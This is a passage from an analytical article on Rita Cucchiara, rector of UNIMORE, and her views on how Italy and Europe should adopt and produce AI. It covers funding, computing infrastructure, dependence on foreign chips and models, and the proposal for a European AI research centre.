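### Hiring as a rector

Since November 2025 Cucchiara has run a university that must make the same choices. Slides from her *Piano Strategico UniMORE* (2026) place recruitment in a three-year plan, between the university's six-year strategy and its departments' plans. They describe the ministry's ordinary grant as the "result of performance and past choices".

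In 2023 she blamed the shortage of AI teachers on a lack of special support, whereas here she attributes the grant partly to the university itself. The two views are compatible, because a university can win a larger share of the national budget through good research even when the total budget is too small.

She has little extra money to work with. UNIMORE's ordinary grant rose by 0.31% in 2026, to €130.6 million. The increase of about €400,000 has to be spread across every department and every kind of cost. Reggionline, a local news site, attributed the rise partly to the quality of the university's research. By July, enrolments for the new academic year were about 4.5% higher than at the same point in 2025.

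## How does Cucchiara think Italy and Europe should compete in AI?

Cucchiara thinks that only a European effort can match the American and Asian technology companies. She also wants Italian firms to build some of their own AI instead of buying all of it. In 2026, she described UNIMORE's job as adapting open models to the needs of industry.

### Adopting AI and producing it

In her 2023 evidence to parliament, Cucchiara wrote that Italy and Europe should not think they had "missed the train", because AI was still changing quickly and universities and research centres across Europe had skilled people. But she wrote that competing with the giants would require work on a European scale.

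New methods can wipe out an old lead, so rapid change gives latecomers some hope, but if each generation of models costs more than the last, the richest companies will keep winning. In *L'Italia nell'era dell'IA*, a review for the Leonardo foundation, Floridi and Lovecchio (2026) put private American investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024. Italians spent €1.2 billion on AI software and services that year. The two figures measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

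Cucchiara advised companies that AI could check product quality, predict machine failures and help designers. Most such systems start from a ready-made "backbone", which a firm can get from a large technology company or an Italian supplier. Engineers then have to build the rest around each firm's own processes, because manufacturers cannot risk sharing their know-how.

Cucchiara wrote that Italian companies were beginning to see "non-adoption" as the greatest risk in AI. She added a second risk, "non-production", because firms that built no AI themselves could lose know-how and competitiveness. She wanted investment in joint projects among research centres, IT firms and companies in the same supply chain, though she admitted that the companies would be hard to bring together. Large international technology companies could take part too, but she thought national production necessary in some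 sectors, including defence, energy, telecommunications and health.

Not every firm needs to build its own AI. A tile maker can buy accounting software without losing its expertise in making tiles, and perhaps the same is true of a system for spotting cracked tiles. Her argument is strongest where the supplier would learn something valuable from the firm's data and could use it to serve a rival. A contract can forbid this, but a small manufacturer has little bargaining power against a large technology company.

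AI adoption in Italy has risen quickly since she wrote. According to *L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a Bank of Italy paper, 32% of firms with at least 20 employees used AI at the start of 2026, but only 5% used it intensively. Most adopters used it to improve existing processes, not to develop new products or services. Italy's statistics office, which also counts smaller firms, found that 16.4% used AI in 2025, twice the share of a year earlier. Floridi and Lovecchio reported that this was still below the EU average of 20% and Germany's 26%. Within Italy, 53.1% of large companies used AI, compared with 15.7% of small and medium-sized ones.

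Failure to adopt AI is therefore becoming less of a problem, at least in large companies. There is less evidence that companies are producing AI, although the figures do not separate firms that built a system from firms that bought one. About 59% of companies that had considered AI and decided against it told the statistics office that a lack of skills was a reason, which supports Cucchiara's emphasis on training.

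### "We do not compete with OpenAI"

In 2023 Cucchiara said that only the big technology companies had been able to build the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, which she estimated cost tens of millions of dollars. She hoped that "European or national" answers would soon follow, and asked for more investment in systems suited to Italy's language, law and culture. She was more confident about finance, where she thought Italian and European developers were already at the forefront because banks and insurers owned the data.

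By April 2026 she sounded less ambitious. "We do not compete with OpenAI or large language models," she told *La Repubblica*, according to AImageLab's summary. The university would instead customise open-source models for particular problems in fields from manufacturing to finance.

Cucchiara's 2026 remarks look like a retreat from her 2023 position because she was answering a different question. In 2023 she was advising parliament on what Italy and Europe should do, whereas in 2026 she was a rector describing one university. She had already assumed in 2023 that most factory systems would start from someone else's model. In the 2026 interview she still called for a European strategy, with investment in infrastructure, research and people, so that Europe would not come to depend on imported know-how.

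She repeated the point in June 2026 at Forum PA, a conference on public administration. She said Italy had to use AI responsibly "and, at the same time, produce it", according to Bologna 2000's *La Rettrice Unimore porta l'intelligenza artificiale dentro l'alleanza tra università, imprese* (2026). She suggested that FAIR could link universities, companies and the financial system after the PNRR. Mario Nobile, the head of AgID, wanted universities, banks and large national companies to guide smaller firms, which might otherwise buy tools they did not need.

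Her laboratory also still works on large models through ELLIOT, a European project to build open ones that handle text, images and video. Lorenzo Baraldi, who presented FAIR's MORE prototype in 2024, leads projects that use millions of hours of GPU time on public supercomputers, according to UNIMORE. (GPUs are the chips that do most of the computing in AI.) Cucchiara probably meant that UNIMORE was not trying to build a general-purpose rival to ChatGPT.

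A division of labour therefore explains her statements better than a change of mind. She sat on the committee that in 2024 wanted Italy to build its own models. The summary of the interview mentions only a European strategy, so she may have become less hopeful about purely national models, but a short summary is weak evidence that she has dropped the idea.

Two months after the interview, Europe began the kind of project she had hoped for. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced that a group led by Domyn, an Italian company, would develop an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages. The model is planned to have more than 400 billion parameters, or adjustable values, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. The version of FAIR's Minerva released in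 November 2024 had 7 billion. A larger model is not necessarily better, and the American and Chinese companies will have made further progress by the time EUROPA finishes.

### Research networks and computing power

Cucchiara's main example of European scale in 2023 was ELLIS, a network of machine-learning research groups with a unit in Modena. She credited it with bringing European projects and investment to Italy. She named ELSA and ELIAS, and UNIMORE has since joined ELLIOT as well:

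- ELSA covers the security of AI, including the detection of deepfakes. Its members include UNIMORE and Leonardo, the Italian aerospace and defence company.
- ELIAS covers sustainability. UNIMORE's work for it includes federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The University of Trento coordinates the project.
- ELLIOT covers large open models, with a particular focus on video.

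In March 2026 ELLIOT's partners met for two days in Modena, followed by a workshop with another European project, MINERVA, according to the UniMORE AI Center's *Inauguration Event* (2026). MINERVA concerns AI and supercomputing and is separate from FAIR's language model.

The occasion was the opening of UNIMORE's AI Center on 13 March. According to Reggionline, the building cost over €3 million, including €2 million from the regional government. It has room for 60 researchers and doctoral candidates, and its 25 servers have 101 GPUs and a computing power of about 4 petaflops, or 4 million billion calculations a second. UNIMORE bought some of this equipment through PNRR projects, including FAIR, and received some as donations.

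In its summary of the interview, AImageLab said the centre was established "in collaboration with NVIDIA", the American company that dominates the AI chip market. But UNIMORE's announcement lists NVIDIA as one of several partners, along with Tetra Pak, the energy company Eni, the financial-software firm Prometeia and AMD, a rival chipmaker. At the opening, the university signed an agreement with AMD on models for robots and self-driving vehicles, and another with Tetra Pak.

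The link with NVIDIA predates the building. In January 2020, CINI announced that the first Italian branch of NVIDIA's AI Technology Center would open at UNIMORE (CINI, 2020). NVIDIA reported that Cucchiara, who then directed CINI's AI laboratory, said the company's expertise would "help secure Italy's position as a top player" in AI education, research and industry. Her plan has thus included working with an American supplier for at least six years.

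A hundred GPUs are enough to adapt an existing model for a factory, but far too few to train a leading one. To do that, Italian researchers need something like IT4LIA, an "AI factory" in Bologna that combines supercomputers with help for their users. CINECA, the universities' computing consortium, runs it. Italy and EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, each pay half of the investment of about €430 million, according to AI4I (2024), an Italian institute for industrial AI that contributes to the project. Other Italian backers include the research ministry, the Emilia-Romagna region and FBK. Austria and Slovenia also take part.

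EuroHPC JU expects IT4LIA to offer more than 20,000 GPUs, about 200 times as many as Modena has. The total includes the GPUs in CINECA's existing Leonardo supercomputer and its extension, LISA, which opened in June 2026. A new machine designed for AI was due at the beginning of 2026, but EuroHPC JU didn't sign the contract with E4 Computer Engineering and Dell until April 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

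Small firms may benefit more from advice than from the machines. Europe's 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas" offer free, customised support to small companies and start-ups, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). This could help with the skills shortage if enough qualified people work there.

### Foreign chips and foreign models

At the time of Floridi and Lovecchio's review, Italy was the only European country with two of the continent's five most powerful supercomputers. Eni's HPC6, at 477.9 petaflops, ranked second in Europe and sixth in the world. CINECA's Leonardo, at 241.2 petaflops, ranked fifth in Europe and tenth in the world. But HPC6 belongs to an energy company, so academic researchers cannot count on using it.

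The reviewers were blunter about the chips in such machines. They estimated that NVIDIA had 80% to 95% of the market for GPUs that train AI, and called dependence on the company a critical weakness. American limits on chip exports to China had shown that Washington was willing to use chips to apply political pressure. The reviewers also thought Italy's dependence on American platforms was "structural", and that Italy could not end it in the short or medium term. CINECA and FAIR supplied data for the review, so its criticisms are more persuasive than its praise.

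Europe's publicly funded AI factories also rely on American suppliers. They are adopting NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, according to Adnkronos' *35 nuovi supercomputer NVIDIA AI per l'Europa* (2026). UNIMORE's agreement with AMD gives the university a second supplier, but AMD is also American.

In late 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, publishes the open-weight Kimi models. A team in Modena that wanted to adapt the best open model for a local manufacturer would probably start with a Chinese model and run it on American chips.

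The supply of open models also depends on foreign politics. In July 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging the US government not to impose premature restrictions on downloadable models. Microsoft, Meta and the French company Mistral were among the signatories, as Il Foglio's *Italy stands to benefit from open-source AI models* (2026) reported.

"Sovereignty" is therefore too strong a word for what Cucchiara's plan can deliver. Still, a downloaded model is much harder to take away than an online service. If Moonshot stopped publishing its models, an Italian company could keep running its copy on chips it already owned, without sending its data abroad. The system would gradually become outdated, but being a few months behind hardly matters for spotting faults on a packaging line. The company would also keep the data and engineers it needed to switch to another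 model, perhaps EUROPA's.

Floridi and Lovecchio gave similar advice. They wanted Italy to use several suppliers, keep its data in the country and concentrate on specialised applications, while building its own technology in a few niches such as Italian language models.

This defence works less well in the sectors where Cucchiara wanted national production. A defence ministry or a hospital might reasonably refuse a model whose training data it could not examine, and published parameters do not reveal that data. Cucchiara had supported a related argument in November 2023, when she signed the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*. The signatories wanted the EU's AI Act to regulate the developers of large models, most of them outside Europe. They argued that otherwise small European firms would be legally responsible for products built on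 models they could not control.

It also does not cover the closed services her own university uses. UNIMORE planned to give students and researchers access to Google's Gemini Edu and NotebookLM from September 2026, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale all'università* (2026). It had also arranged a day with OpenAI in July, and the programme, UNIMORE's *GenAI and Agents* (2026), lists Cucchiara as giving the welcome. OpenAI employees were to train researchers to use the company's tools, then discuss its future products in a closed session.

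This fits half of her advice, since she wants Italians to adopt AI. Zazoom's *La rettrice Rita Cucchiara* (2026) reported that in an August interview she called it anachronistic not to use AI. But if researchers come to rely on American services for everyday work, the university will find it harder to stop using them, whatever it does with open models in the laboratory.

### A network or a single European centre?

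Some of Europe's best-known scientists want something more centralised than ELLIS. *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (Contucci, Parisi et al., 2025) proposes a non-profit research centre with a physical base, a small permanent staff and growing computing power. Giorgio Parisi is an Italian physicist and Nobel laureate, and the first signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of modern AI.

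Cucchiara is not among them, although two of her UNIMORE colleagues, Claudio Giberti and Cecilia Vernia, are. So is Giuseppe De Pietro, apparently the president of the FAIR foundation. She could have signed the online petition later, but the names of its 1,714 signatories are not public. *Un centro europeo per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), from Italy's national academy of sciences, the Accademia dei Lincei, gives the programme for a debate about the centre, held in Rome on 26 February 2026, and does not list her. According to the academy, the research minister, Anna Maria Bernini, gave the proposal her full support at the debate. None of this shows that Cucchiara opposes the proposal.

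The two approaches have much in common. Contucci and colleagues promised to work with existing networks and computing centres, and wanted small teams to develop efficient models in fields where Europe is strong, such as robotics and health care. They also favoured open-source models, but only if these did not endanger the public. The Italian text, *Verso un Centro Europeo di Ricerca sull'Intelligenza Artificiale*, omits that condition.

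They differ more on how to work with industry. Contucci and colleagues wanted a centre independent of corporate agendas, with a separate body to manage its work with companies. In Modena, companies work alongside the researchers. This makes it easier to learn what a factory needs, but it may steer research towards whatever local firms will pay for.

A single centre would be better able than a network to train a large model, which needs one budget and one team for several years. Il Sole 24 Ore pointed out that earlier proposals for an AI equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, never produced a headquarters, a common budget or unified management. A network is easier to start and keeps expertise close to local industry, but it leaves researchers on their own universities' contracts and pay, so it does little to raise the salaries that Cucchiara blames for their departure. A European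 centre could offer better terms, but only to its own small staff. It might well recruit some of them from universities like hers.
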